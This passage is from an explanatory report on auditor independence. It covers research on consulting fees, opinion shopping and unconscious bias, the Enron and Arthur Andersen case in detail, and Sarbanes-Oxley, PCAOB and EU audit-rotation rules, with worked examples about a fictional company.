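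The auditor would lose ten times as much by upsetting Northfield, yet Northfield is the client it has reason to be strict with, because Northfield has more shareholders who might sue and more analysts who might spot the error. But if the auditor also earns $400,000 a year from consulting for Northfield, F rises to $6 million and the expected loss from reporting rises to $2.4 million, so staying silent costs less than reporting.

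The theory therefore does not predict whether auditors treat big clients more leniently. The answer also depends on whether losing a client would hurt the whole firm or mainly one office. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, calculated that every client accounted for less than 0.2 percent of its auditor's business, measured by clients' sales, at each of the Big Five, then the largest accounting firms. But local offices sign the clients and write the reports, and the average client accounted for about 8 percent of an office's business. Losing a big client could lead to staff cuts and lower pay for the office's partners.

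Reynolds and Francis cite research from 1990 which found that offices whose audits the SEC had criticised had more trouble keeping and winning clients than other offices of the same firm. A very large client can also put the whole firm at great risk. If General Motors' investors had sued over a 10 percent fall in its market value, their claim would have exceeded the yearly worldwide revenue of any Big Five firm.

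### Bias that auditors do not notice

The inequality describes an auditor who knows that something is wrong and decides whether to say so. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) argues that deliberate corruption of this kind is the exception, and that most compromised auditors sincerely believe their favourable conclusions.

Psychologists have found that people who want a particular answer look for facts that support it and examine unwelcome facts more critically. An auditor might accept a client's hopeful sales plan for old tools after one reading, but ask for three more documents before believing a gloomy one. People are also more willing to go along with someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves, and an auditor's job is to approve or reject figures that managers have already prepared.

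Small concessions can then grow. In an example from Moore and colleagues, an auditor lets a doubtful accounting practice pass in the first year. In the second year the client goes slightly further, and objecting would mean admitting that the first decision was wrong. By the third year the auditor approves a clear breach of the rules, hoping that the client will fix it before the next audit, and by the fourth the auditor and client are working together to hide what they did in earlier years. At each step the auditor can accept the certain, immediate loss that comes with objecting or stay silent and risk a worse one later, and people facing such a choice tend to take the risk.

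At SEC hearings in 2000, the accounting industry's lobbyists and the heads of the Big Five said that nobody had shown that consulting work had tainted a single audit. Gary Shamis, representing the profession, testified that accountants "would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being". Moore and colleagues reply that if the bias is unconscious, no auditor will write an incriminating memo, because no auditor intends to do wrong. They compare proving bias in a single audit to proving that smoking caused a particular smoker's cancer.

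Unconscious bias would explain the lack of incriminating memos, but it also makes the theory hard to refute, since unbiased auditors would leave none either. Experiments provide better support. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) found that people affiliated with an interested party slanted their judgments towards it, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgments matched their public ones, which suggests that they believed what they said. An experiment can't show how large the effect is among professionals who have standards to follow and colleagues who review their work, but Moore, Tetlock and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which professionals had the same biases as other people.

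If Moore, Tetlock and colleagues are right, higher fines will do less than the inequality implies, because an auditor who sees no error at Northfield will not weigh the penalty for hiding one. Fines might still help if they make auditors check their own reasoning, but Moore and colleagues doubt that a distant and uncertain lawsuit can influence an auditor as much as a client who is in the room.

### Two studies of consulting fees

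Until 2001, outsiders usually could not see how much a company paid its auditor. In 1978 the SEC began requiring companies to disclose the non-audit services, such as consulting and tax work, that they bought from their auditors. It dropped the rule in 1982 because it thought the information was of too little use to investors. The SEC's *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*, in force from February 2001, required disclosure again, in the proxy statements that companies send to shareholders before a vote.

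The disclosures surprised the regulator, which had relied on data suggesting that only about a quarter of audit clients bought other services from their auditors. Among the first 3,074 companies in one sample, more than 95 percent bought such services, and the average company spent about as much on them as on the audit.

In *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) tested whether non-audit fees made auditors less willing to add a going-concern paragraph. They found no significant link between going-concern paragraphs and non-audit fees, audit fees or total fees. Nor did they find one for fees higher than a company's characteristics would predict. In their view, auditors' fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighs what they could gain by giving in to a client.

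Fees may matter less for going-concern warnings than for other decisions because, as *There's No Place Like Home* points out, a failing client is unlikely to pay much in future whatever the auditor writes. If Harrow Instruments, the fictional equipment maker, survives, its auditor might earn another $200,000 from it. If the auditor puts Harrow's chance of survival at one in four, the expected fees are only $50,000, and there is a three-in-four chance of a collapse, after which investors may sue. The low expected fees and the risk of a lawsuit both favour a warning. The same auditor might still give way to pressure from Northfield.

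Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) looked for signs of leniency at companies of all kinds, using the sample of 3,074. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices* describes their tests, one of which compared companies' profits with analysts' forecasts. When profit is one cent per share below the forecast, managers can often make up the difference by adjusting an estimate, provided the auditor agrees. Companies that paid high non-audit fees were less likely to fall just short of the forecast and more likely to match it or beat it by a cent. A typical company's chance of matching it or beating it by a cent was 8 percent higher if its share of non-audit fees was in the highest quarter of companies rather than the lowest.

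Another test used accruals, the part of a company's profit that it has not received in cash. Suppose Northfield reports a profit of $15 million but took in only $6 million of cash from its operations. Its accruals are $9 million, or 6 percent of its $150 million of assets. Researchers estimate what is normal for an industry with a formula such as this one, in which every amount is divided by the previous year's assets:

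expected accruals = a × 1 + b × growth in sales + c × property and equipment

If the formula gives 2 percent for Northfield, the other 4 percent counts as "discretionary", meaning managers may have chosen it. Companies with high non-audit fees tended to have larger discretionary accruals, whether positive or negative. But a third test found no link between these fees and small increases in profit over the previous year. Nelson attributed this to investors at the time caring more about forecasts.

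The two studies need not contradict each other. Auditors may refuse to suppress a warning about a company's survival, because a bankruptcy would soon expose them, but still accept a generous estimate that nobody can prove wrong. That would fit the theory of unconscious bias, since estimates leave the most room for wishful reading. The results could also arise without auditor bias. Fast growth may lead a company to buy more consulting and also produce unusual accruals, and managers can meet a forecast by persuading analysts to lower it. Frankel and colleagues adjusted for several such differences, but they could not observe everything that leads a company to hire consultants. Other researchers soon disputed their findings.

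*Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* notes that studies may find no effect because going-concern paragraphs and discretionary accruals are too crude to detect one. DeFond and colleagues had raised this possibility themselves.

### Large clients of small offices

Reynolds and Francis tested whether an audit office goes easy on the clients it most depends on. They began with 6,747 American companies that had Big Five auditors in fiscal 1996, and identified the office from the letterhead of each audit report. The 499 offices had between 1 and 139 listed clients each. They then selected 2,439 companies that had lost money or used up cash in their operations, of which 224 had received a going-concern paragraph.

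After adjusting for financial condition, size and earlier warnings, they found that auditors were slightly more likely to warn the clients that mattered most to their office. A client with a share 10 percentage points larger had an estimated 13 percent higher odds of a warning, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). Important clients also had smaller discretionary accruals, but the difference was small. Accruals averaged 8.7 percent of assets, and shares 10 percentage points larger were associated with a reduction of only 0.4 percent of assets.

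Francis, who held a professorship named after the accounting firm KPMG, sent the draft to the SEC in September 2000 as evidence about its proposed limits on consulting. He wrote that there was no evidence that depending on a large client's fees made auditors lenient.

However, the measure of dependence was weak. Companies did not yet disclose fees, so Reynolds and Francis estimated each client's share of an office's business from the logarithm of its sales, which shrinks the gap between large and small companies. If an office audits one company with $1 billion of sales and another with $10 million, the first has 99 percent of the sales but only 60 percent of the business by this estimate. The measure therefore mostly reflects how few clients an office has. The study may show that small offices were a little stricter, but it gives less support to the claim that auditors were strict with the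 clients that paid them most.

### Later fee studies

Studies of actual fees have had mixed results. *Audit fees, nonaudit fees, and auditor reporting on stressed companies* found that struggling American manufacturers with higher audit fees were more likely to receive a going-concern paragraph, while non-audit fees made no significant difference. This could be because a company in trouble takes longer to audit, although the link remained after the study accounted for warnings and fees affecting each other. *Auditor Fees and Going-Concern Reporting Decisions on Bankrupt Companies* examined 203 companies that went bankrupt between 2002 and 2013 and found no significant relation between fees and whether the auditor had given a going-concern warning.

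The results depend on the years studied. In 2001, American auditors were as likely to issue going-concern opinions to clients on which they depended heavily for fees as to other clients. By 2003, after the Enron scandal and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, they were more likely to issue them to the clients they depended on. *Did SOX influence the association between fee dependence and auditors' propensity* extended the data to 2011 and found that this link had largely disappeared after 2003. Kao, Li and Zhang think auditors became stricter for a while because the public was watching.

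Australian evidence is less reassuring. Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found that auditors who earned higher non-audit fees from a distressed client were significantly less likely to add a going-concern warning to its report. The fees may have made these auditors lenient, but the consulting work may also have taught them more about their clients, helping them recognise which ones would recover.

American studies of going-concern paragraphs mostly suggest that auditors do not keep quiet about failing companies in exchange for consulting fees. There is less reason to be confident that such fees don't influence estimates and other judgments that outsiders cannot see.

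### Whether companies dismiss strict auditors

Opinion shopping means changing auditors, or threatening to, in order to get a more favourable opinion. Early evidence suggested that companies seldom did it. *How Independent Are the Independent Auditors?* examined 1,800 audits by the eight largest firms from 1971 to 1973. The auditors qualified 14 percent of their opinions on substantive grounds, at a time when they could still use "subject to" qualifications for uncertainty. Yet the 600 clients changed auditors only 23 times, mostly when growing companies left small audit firms.

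Chow and Rice (1982) compared companies that had received qualified opinions with others registered with the SEC. Companies changed auditors more often after a qualified opinion, but they did not systematically move to firms that qualified fewer opinions. Limited evidence also suggested that those that switched did not receive more clean opinions afterwards.

Lennox (2000) showed why comparing opinions before and after a change of auditor can be misleading. Suppose a company that received a warning last year has an 80 percent chance of another if it keeps its auditor, and a 60 percent chance if it changes. If it changes, it will probably still receive a warning, so the change will seem to have achieved nothing, although it cut the risk by a quarter. A company can also shop successfully for a favorable opinion by keeping its present auditor, if that auditor is more lenient than the alternative.

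Lennox therefore used a statistical model to estimate what opinion each company would have received if it had made the opposite choice. He found that British companies would have received unfavourable reports more often, which suggests that they shopped for opinions successfully.

The American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019) summarises an American study by Chung, Sonu, Zang and Choi, which took a similar approach to about 3,560 distressed companies over nine years. The researchers estimated that 57 percent of the companies shopped for opinions. Of the shoppers, 16 percent received a going-concern paragraph, compared with 28 percent of the others. Among 142 companies that filed for bankruptcy, 45 percent of the shoppers had received a clean opinion without a warning, compared with 19 percent of the rest.

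The researchers had no record of what managers intended. They counted a company as a shopper if it chose whichever option, keeping or changing its auditor, the model associated with a lower risk of a warning. Companies that decided by tossing a coin would count as shoppers half the time, so 57 percent is only 7 percentage points above chance. The gap in warnings also results partly from this definition.

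Their finding on misstatements is harder to dismiss. Shoppers that changed auditors went on to have more misstatements than non-shoppers, while shoppers that kept their auditor did not. The researchers suggest that a new auditor is more exposed to pressure because it has not yet recovered the cost of learning the business, as DeAngelo's theory implies. *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?* similarly found that opportunistic changes in accounting estimates became more common after companies changed auditors. A company may therefore gain from a more compliant auditor even if it would have received a clean opinion anyway.

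Auditors also seem to have less to fear when someone other than the managers they have criticised decides whether to dismiss them. Carcello and Neal (2003) studied American companies that had just received a going-concern paragraph for the first time. These companies were less likely to dismiss their auditor if the audit committee, the group of directors that oversees the audit, had more members independent of management, more board experience and smaller shareholdings in the company. The committee might not be the cause, since well-run companies may both choose such directors and treat their auditors better.

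### Chinese clients leave stricter auditors

In the mid-1990s, the Chinese government introduced auditing standards intended to make auditors more independent, which allowed something closer to a test of cause and effect. DeFond, Wong and Li (2000) found that auditors then gave unfavourable reports about nine times as often as before.

Many companies responded by avoiding the auditors that had become strict. The large audit firms, which were the most likely to issue unfavourable reports, lost market share to smaller ones. DeFond, Wong and Li called this a flight from audit quality. They argued that Chinese companies had little reason to want an independent auditor because investors did not reward them for having one.

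The reform affected the whole market, so a few troubled companies choosing unusual auditors can't explain the rise in unfavourable reports. But other things were changing in China at the same time, and the large audit firms could have lost clients for other reasons, such as price. Still, the reporting rules did change what auditors wrote, and clients remained free to switch auditors. Over time, that freedom could undo part of a reform that doesn't address how auditors are chosen.

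### What a company must disclose when its auditor leaves

American regulators try to make opinion shopping visible. A listed company must report a change of auditor within four business days on Form 8-K, the SEC's form for announcing important events. Item 4.01 requires the company to state whether the auditor resigned, declined to continue or was dismissed, and whether the audit committee approved the decision. The company must also disclose any adverse, qualified or otherwise modified report from the past two years, including one with a going-concern paragraph.

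The company must describe any disagreement with the auditor in the same two years or since, over accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit, that the auditor would have mentioned in its report had it not been settled. If Northfield's managers fought the $4 million write-down of old tools, gave in, and dismissed the auditor in the spring, they would have to disclose the dispute even though the published accounts were correct. Northfield would also have to ask the old auditor to write to the SEC saying whether it agrees with the company's description of the dispute, and publish the letter. If managers had consulted the new auditor before hiring it about how it would treat the tools, they might have to disclose that as well.

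The rule does not require a company to give its reason for changing auditors. Early differences of opinion also do not count as disagreements if new facts settle them to the auditor's satisfaction, so if an auditor lets managers persuade it, there may be nothing to report.

*Determinants and consequences of auditor switching during fiscal year‐end audit fieldwork* examined companies that changed auditors while the annual audit was under way. These companies were riskier than those that changed earlier, and in their first year with the new auditor they were more likely to announce restatements and to receive going-concern opinions. The study did not find that they disclosed more adverse events on Form 8-K, so investors may learn more from the timing of a change than from the company's explanation. The extra going-concern opinions also suggest that if these companies were shopping for a lenient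 auditor, many did not find one.

### Why the data cannot settle the question

Nearly all of these studies compare companies that differ in many ways besides their fees. A company with falling sales is more likely to receive a warning, argue with its auditor, look for a cheaper one and go bankrupt, even if none of these causes another. As in the bankruptcy studies, researchers cannot adjust for what auditors learn in private. Auditors also choose their clients, so a cautious auditor may turn away a company it expects to criticise, and the company then ends up with a more lenient one without having looked for it.

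Threats are even harder to study, because a threat that works leaves no public record. Suppose that managers at 100 companies threaten to dismiss their auditors over a planned warning. If 90 auditors give in and the other 10 lose their clients, the public sees 10 dismissals and 90 reports without a warning. If all 100 give in, there are no dismissals, and auditors seem to have nothing to fear. The 23 changes of auditor among 600 companies in the 1970s could therefore mean that clients tolerated criticism, or that auditors avoided criticism that clients would not tolerate.

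To separate these explanations, researchers would have to take the choice of auditor away from some companies at random and leave it with others, as economists did with pollution audits in Gujarat, India.

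## Enron and Arthur Andersen

Outsiders rarely learn what an auditor privately thinks of a client. Enron, an energy company in Houston, is an exception because congressional investigators subpoenaed emails, notes, risk ratings and other documents from its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Enron was the seventh largest listed company in the United States when it filed for bankruptcy on December 2, 2001. Andersen, one of the Big Five accounting firms, had audited Enron since the company was created in 1985.

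Andersen could have qualified its opinion on Enron's accounts, rejected them or declined to judge them. It gave them an unqualified opinion for every year from 1997 to 2000, according to the Texas State Board of Public Accountancy's *Petitioner's Amended Complaint*, part of a disciplinary case against seven accountants. In November 2001, Enron announced that the accounts for all four years were wrong.

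### How a partnership hid Enron's debts

Enron needed a lot of money for its new businesses but did not want to report more debt, because that would have endangered the credit rating its energy trading depended on. It therefore set up separate partnerships that could borrow instead. A company must normally include the debts of businesses it controls in its own accounts, but the rules of the time made an exception for special purpose entities, which are set up for a narrow task such as buying and leasing out equipment.

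A company could leave a special-purpose entity out of its accounts if an independent investor controlled the entity, supplied at least 3 percent of its capital, and was at real risk of losing that money. Robert Herdman, the SEC's chief accountant, told the U.S. House of Representatives in December 2001 that banks would often have been happy to lend such an entity all the money it needed. The 3 percent requirement was meant to make the entity more than an extension of the company behind it.

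*Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002) describes how Enron broke this rule with a partnership called Chewco. Enron's board had asked the three, all directors, to investigate. Winokur had served on the board throughout, so he took no part in judging the board's conduct.

Since 1993, Enron and CalPERS, a pension fund for public employees in California, had jointly controlled an investment partnership called JEDI. Because they shared control, Enron did not report JEDI's debts as its own. In 1997 CalPERS agreed to give up its share for $383 million, and Enron needed a new partner to keep those debts off its balance sheet. It created Chewco, put an Enron employee, Michael Kopper, in charge of it, and raised the money from three sources:

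- $240 million in a loan from the British bank Barclays, which Enron guaranteed
- $132 million in a loan from JEDI itself
- $11.5 million in equity, which was 3 percent of the total

Enron could not find an outside investor to provide the equity. Kopper and a friend put in $125,000. Barclays supplied the other $11.4 million through contracts worded so that the bank could call the money a loan while Enron called it an investment. Barclays also demanded $6.6 million in cash as security, which came from JEDI.

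Barclays could not lose the part of its money that the cash protected. Of the $11.5 million in equity, only $4.9 million was therefore at risk, or 1.3 percent of Chewco's capital instead of 3 percent. Enron should have included both Chewco and JEDI in its accounts from the start. It did so only in the restatement of November 2001, which also corrected the treatment of a partnership created in 1999:

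| Year | Net income first reported | Reduction | Debt added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | $105 million | $28 million | $711 million |
| 1998 | $703 million | $133 million | $561 million |
| 1999 | $893 million | $248 million | $685 million |
| 2000 | $979 million | $99 million | $628 million |

The correction for 1997 removed 27 percent of the year's profit. An auditor who knew the facts could not have called an error of that size immaterial.

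### How Enron avoided reporting losses

Enron also owned shares in other companies and counted changes in their value as profit or loss each quarter. By 2000 many of these shares had risen sharply, and managers wanted protection in case prices fell. A company can normally pay a bank to bear any loss, an arrangement called a hedge. Enron's holdings were too large and too hard to sell for that to be practical, so it created four special purpose entities called Raptors.

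The outside money came from LJM2, a partnership run by Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow. LJM2 put $30 million into the first Raptor, and Enron contributed shares and rights to shares worth about $537 million at market prices. Before the Raptor hedged anything, it paid LJM2 $41 million, so LJM2 had already recovered its investment and made a profit.

If one of Enron's holdings fell by $100 million, Enron would record the loss but also a $100 million gain, because the Raptor had promised to cover the loss. Reported profit would stay the same. But the Raptor could pay mainly with Enron's own shares. "In effect, Enron was hedging risk with itself," Powers and his colleagues wrote, and Enron's shareholders still bore the loss.

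In the second half of 2000, the Raptors accounted for $532 million of Enron's $650 million in pre-tax profit. The scheme could work only while Enron's share price held up. In 2001 the holdings and Enron's shares fell together, and the Raptors could no longer pay what they owed.

### What Andersen knew

Andersen's auditors found errors in Enron's 1997 accounts and proposed adjustments of $51 million. Enron refused, and Andersen waived the adjustments as immaterial, although they came to almost half of the year's net income of $105 million. Joseph Berardino, Andersen's chief executive, defended the decision before Congress in December 2001. Large one-off charges had reduced Enron's profit in 1997, so Andersen had compared the errors with Enron's normal earnings, of which they were less than 8 percent. Setting aside unusual charges can be reasonable, but this test was still looser than the common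 5 percent rule.

By its own account, Andersen knew less about Chewco. The Los Angeles Times' *Enron Was Warned of Violations, Auditor Says* reported that Andersen told Congress that Enron had described the $11.4 million in 1997 as a large bank's stake in the partnership. Berardino testified that Enron had not told the firm about the cash security. Andersen's files did record JEDI's payment to Chewco that supplied this cash, but Powers and colleagues could not establish whether the auditors should have worked out what the payment was for.

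Andersen was open in private about its general unease with Enron's accounting. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002) describes a meeting of Enron's audit committee in London in February 1999. Andersen's auditors gave the directors a one-page table that graded aspects of Enron's accounting as high, medium or low risk. Every issue on the page had at least one "high". David Duncan, who led Andersen's work for Enron, spoke from a longer list that the directors did not receive. He had written on that list, "Obviously, we are on board with all of these, but many push limits".

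At the London meeting, Andersen did not recommend any change, and no director asked for one. Andersen gave the committee similar briefings once or twice a year until 2001. Robert Jaedicke, the committee's chairman and a former accounting professor, later testified that he did not remember hearing that the accounting pushed limits. He said the auditors usually expressed comfort with the deals when directors asked for their view.

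Andersen also put Enron in its "Maximum" risk category in 1999 and 2000, and noted "Form over substance transactions" in its assessments. On February 5, 2001, 14 senior partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. According to an email written the next day, they discussed Fastow's conflict of interest, how much profit came from the partnerships, and Enron's aggressive structuring of its deals. They decided to keep Enron because they believed they had the right people and procedures to manage the risk. A week later, Duncan told the audit committee to expect an unqualified opinion.

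Andersen could not have expressed some of these private concerns through its audit opinion. An auditor who thought that an aggressive method was just within the rules had to give the accounts a clean opinion, even if it privately rated the method "high risk". A section on critical audit matters, had it existed then, might have let Andersen tell investors how difficult its judgments had been. But Enron's accounting for Chewco and the 1999 partnership broke the rules, and the existing types of opinion were adequate for reporting that.

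### The removal of Carl Bass

Carl Bass was a senior partner in Andersen's Professional Standards Group, a central team that advised local offices on difficult accounting questions. Bass objected to some of Enron's methods, and the partners in charge of the client overruled him. In March 2001, at Enron's request, Andersen removed Bass from his role overseeing Enron's accounting. Enron's directors told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that they had not known about the request.

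Enron got rid of one critic at Andersen but kept the firm, and did not publicly threaten to dismiss it. Enron therefore had no change of auditor to report to the SEC, and studies of auditor changes miss this kind of pressure.

Bass's part in the story is not simple, however, since he was one of the seven accountants in the Texas case.

### The end of Enron and Andersen

In September 2001 Andersen changed its mind about the accounting for the Raptors. On October 16 Enron announced a $544 million charge against profit and a $1.2 billion reduction in shareholders' equity. Most of the reduction corrected a mistake in how Enron had accounted for shares it issued to the Raptors. The Senate subcommittee found that Andersen had advocated the faulty method. On November 8 Enron announced that it would restate its accounts back to 1997, and within a month it was bankrupt. Shareholders lost $70 billion,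 by one count in *The Financial Collapse of Enron* (2002), the record of a U.S. House of Representatives hearing.

Andersen never gave Enron a modified opinion. After Andersen insisted in private that the accounts were wrong, Enron corrected them. Reporters and the SEC were also asking questions by then, so Andersen was not the only source of pressure, but the episode suggests that it had more power over its client than it had used.

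In late October 2001, after the SEC began asking about the partnerships, Andersen's staff in Houston started destroying large numbers of Enron documents and emails. They stopped in November, after the SEC issued a subpoena. Andersen disclosed the shredding in January 2002, and Enron fired the firm on January 17. A week later, a House subcommittee held a hearing, published as the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Destruction of Enron-Related Documents by Andersen Personnel* (2002).

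Prosecutors then charged the whole firm, not just individuals, with obstruction of justice. The indictment, held in a University of Chicago document collection, became public on March 14, 2002. Many clients left. A jury convicted Andersen in June, and by the end of August it had stopped auditing listed companies.

In May 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction. The trial judge's instructions had let jurors convict without finding that Andersen's staff knew they were doing wrong, or that the shredding was linked to a particular official proceeding the staff could foresee. The Court did not rule on the quality of the audits, and its decision came too late to save the firm.

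### Why Andersen approved the accounts

Andersen's leaders blamed Enron for deceiving the firm. Berardino told Congress in February 2002 that Enron had withheld information (CNNMoney, 2002). According to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Enron's auditor admits accounting error* (2001), the firm admitted that its own error accounted for 20 percent of the restated earnings but denied that the error had caused Enron's downfall. The 20 percent figure matches the restatement, in which the 1999 partnership accounts for $103 million of the $508 million in lost profit and Chewco for the rest.

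If Enron did hide the cash security, deception could explain most of the restated profit. It is a much weaker explanation for the Raptors, because Andersen's accountants helped design them. Enron's board also complained that both Andersen and Enron's managers had deceived it. A court-appointed bankruptcy examiner later concluded that Andersen had committed "professional negligence", which the firm denied, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Enron Examiner Says Lay Is Liable*.

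Another explanation is that American accounting had come to depend too much on precise rules. Under a 3 percent threshold, managers are tempted to supply exactly 3 percent equity, and an auditor can then approve the structure without asking who really bears the risk. This helps to explain why Enron built such strange structures, but not why Andersen approved structures that failed the test. The 1999 partnership began with about $84 million in cash and restricted Enron shares but had promised Enron protection worth $104 million, so it had no equity. Powers and colleagues suspect that Andersen valued the shares as if the partnership could sell them freely. That would have made them worth about $130 million, and the partnership would have passed.

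Enron's fees gave Andersen a reason not to examine the company's accounts too closely. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other work, a total of about $1 million a week. That was less than 1 percent of the firm's worldwide revenue, but it mattered a great deal to the partners in Houston who ran the account. When a senator asked Jaedicke whether he had ever known an auditor to admit to being too close to managers, he said no, adding that "they would not last very long if they did that."

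Andersen's consulting for Enron created a conflict of interest beyond the size of the fees. Andersen had charged Enron $5.7 million for advice on Chewco and Fastow's partnerships, so if its auditors had rejected these deals, they would have been rejecting their own firm's advice. The Congressional Research Service (2002) listed the consulting among the important questions in the case, and Congress soon restricted such work. Banning consulting would have removed this conflict, but Enron would still have been a $25 million audit client.

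The treatment of Bass suggests that Andersen's main failure was not acting on the problems it found. The firm had experts who could recognise doubtful accounting, but it let the partners who depended on the client make the final decision. This fits with the explanation about fees, which gave those partners a motive, while the firm's structure gave them the power to act on it. The partners need not have been dishonest. Duncan's note that the firm was "on board" with methods that pushed limits could have come from an auditor who knowingly gave in or from one who had talked himself into agreeing.

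The Enron case shows that auditors can have a clear scale of opinions and serious private doubts and still give no public warning. It cannot show how much each cause contributed, because Andersen had high fees, consulting work, a weak technical office and a deceptive client all at once. It also cannot show how common such failures were, because investigators opened Andersen's files only after Enron collapsed and had no similar reason to study clients whose managers gave way to an auditor's objections.

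### Whether Andersen's fate deters other auditors

Some economists argue that a large audit firm will stay honest to protect its reputation with other clients, and Andersen's collapse seems to support them. The Levin Center's *Congress and the Enron Scandal* notes that Andersen had about 85,000 employees worldwide and went out of business. Many of its clients left before the jury reached a verdict.

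Prosecutors charged Andersen with destroying documents, not with approving false accounts. A conviction would have threatened its right to audit listed companies, so clients had good reason to leave even if they still trusted its work. Andersen's collapse therefore shows that an indictment can destroy an audit firm, but it is weaker evidence that investors and clients punish an auditor's silence when there is no prosecution.

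The punishment also came too late to protect Enron's investors. Andersen waived the $51 million of adjustments more than four years before its indictment, and its partners collected fees throughout that time. A penalty deters people only if they expect it, and the 14 partners who met in February 2001 thought they could manage the risk. Most of the people who lost their jobs had never worked on Enron, and the partners who benefited most from keeping the client bore only part of the harm.

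Andersen's fate could still have frightened other firms. The fee studies suggest that American auditors became stricter afterwards, but not for long. The collapse may even have weakened the threat of prosecution, because it left only four large firms to audit most of the world's biggest companies and so gave prosecutors a strong reason not to destroy another.

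## The independence rules after Sarbanes-Oxley and their effects

Congress responded to the Enron scandal with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which became law on July 30, 2002. Congress tried to weaken the pressures that might keep an auditor from issuing a harsher opinion on a company's accounts, and it created a public body to check auditors' work. It did not change the four types of opinion an auditor can give.

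### Limits on what clients can offer or threaten

Consulting was an obvious target because Andersen had advised Enron on deals that the firm's own auditors then had to judge. Section 201 of U.S. Congress' *Public Law 107–204* (2002), the Act's original text, bars an accounting firm from auditing a listed company while also keeping its books, designing its financial computer systems, valuing its assets, running its internal audits or helping to manage it. The ban also covers actuarial work, investment banking and legal services. The firm may still give tax advice if the client's audit committee approves it in advance.

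If the law stops Northfield Tools, the fictional manufacturer, from buying $400,000 a year of consulting from its auditor, the auditor's expected loss from reporting an error falls from $2.4 million to $800,000. That is well below the $2 million it expects to lose by staying silent.

The SEC's independence rule, *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*, sets a broader test in addition to banning specific services. An auditor fails the test if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would conclude that the auditor cannot judge impartially. The SEC looks first at whether the auditor would be checking its own work, acting as a manager, arguing the client's case, or having interests that it shares with the client or that conflict with the client's.

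Section 203 limits the lead partner on an audit, and the partner who reviews it, to five years in a row, because a partner who has worked with the same managers for a decade may find it hard to doubt them. A successor has less reason to defend old decisions and so could stop small concessions from growing into large ones. But the successor belongs to the same firm, which still wants to keep the client.

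Auditors may also hope for a job with the client. Section 206 bars a firm from auditing a company whose chief executive, finance chief or controller worked on the company's audit for that firm in the year before the new audit began. If Northfield hired one of its auditors straight into one of these jobs, it would have to change audit firms. The rule covers only the most senior jobs, and an auditor who wants one can wait out the year.

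Section 301 takes the choice of auditor away from a listed company's managers and gives it to the audit committee, which must also set the auditor's pay, oversee its work and settle its disputes with managers. Committee members must be directors who accept no consulting fees from the company and have no other tie to it.

Section 204 requires the auditor to tell the audit committee which alternative accounting methods it discussed with managers and which one it preferred. The auditor must also give the committee important written communications with managers, such as a list of errors they left uncorrected. Under this rule, Andersen would have had to show Enron's directors the $51 million of adjustments it waived. However, the directors had heard other warnings and asked for no changes.

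Section 303 prohibits a company's officers and directors from fraudulently influencing, coercing, manipulating or misleading an auditor in order to make the accounts materially misleading. Northfield's finance chief would break this law by hiding returned goods from the auditor. A violation would be much harder to prove if the finance chief honestly disagreed about the value of old tools and mentioned that the company was reviewing its audit contract. Only the SEC can bring a civil case under this section, so investors cannot sue under it.

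The company still pays the auditor under these rules, and Section 301 requires it to provide whatever fee its audit committee sets. The committee is probably a better customer than the managers, because its members did not prepare the accounts. But they sit on the company's board and may dislike a public warning as much as the managers do.

### Inspectors whom clients do not pay directly

Before 2002, American audit firms mostly reviewed one another. The *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (U.S. Congress, 2002) gave that job to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which also registers audit firms and can punish them. Under the Act as amended, the PCAOB is a nonprofit corporation, not a government agency. Exactly two of its five board members must be current or former certified public accountants, so the profession cannot hold a majority. Members work full time and may not share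 in an audit firm's profits.

The PCAOB collects most of its budget through a levy on listed companies, under this formula:

company's share of the levy = its average market value ÷ the total market value of all companies that pay

Suppose the PCAOB needs $300 million and the companies that fund it are together worth $60 trillion. If Northfield is worth $300 million, its share is $1,500. Northfield cannot reduce this bill by choosing a more lenient inspector, and the PCAOB still gets the money if it criticises Northfield's auditor.

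The PCAOB inspects every year the firms with more than 100 listed clients, and smaller ones at least every three years. Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, examine the files and question the staff. They then publish the serious deficiencies they found, without naming the clients.

Inspection makes it riskier for an auditor to give way to Northfield and stay silent, because an inspector may review the audit file while Northfield is still healthy. Without inspection, the auditor would risk exposure mainly if Northfield collapsed or corrected its accounts.

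The SEC oversees the PCAOB, however, and can cancel its penalties. Congress originally let the SEC remove board members only for serious misconduct or failure to do their jobs. The Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2010, so the SEC can now replace the board at will.

### Mandatory rotation of audit firms

Section 207 of the Act required a study of mandatory rotation, a more drastic remedy that would limit how long one firm could audit the same company. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2003 that mandatory rotation might not be the most efficient way to strengthen independence, given the cost and the loss of knowledge about the client. The PCAOB raised the idea again in 2011 and later dropped it.

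A 2014 European Union regulation, which took effect in June 2016, generally requires listed companies, banks and insurers to change audit firms after ten years. A member country may allow up to 20 years if the company invites public bids for the audit, or 24 if two firms audit it jointly. The old firm cannot return for four years. The regulation also bans many non-audit services and caps fees for most of the rest at 70 percent of the average audit fee over the previous three years.

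A fixed end date reduces the future profit an auditor can lose by upsetting a client. Northfield's auditor earns $200,000 a year from the audit, so with two years left it has only $400,000 at stake instead of $2 million. If reporting an error adds 40 percentage points to the chance of dismissal, the auditor's expected loss is $160,000. The auditor also knows that a rival with no reason to protect it will soon examine its work. Under a ten-year limit, Andersen would have left Enron by 1995, before the Chewco partnership existed.

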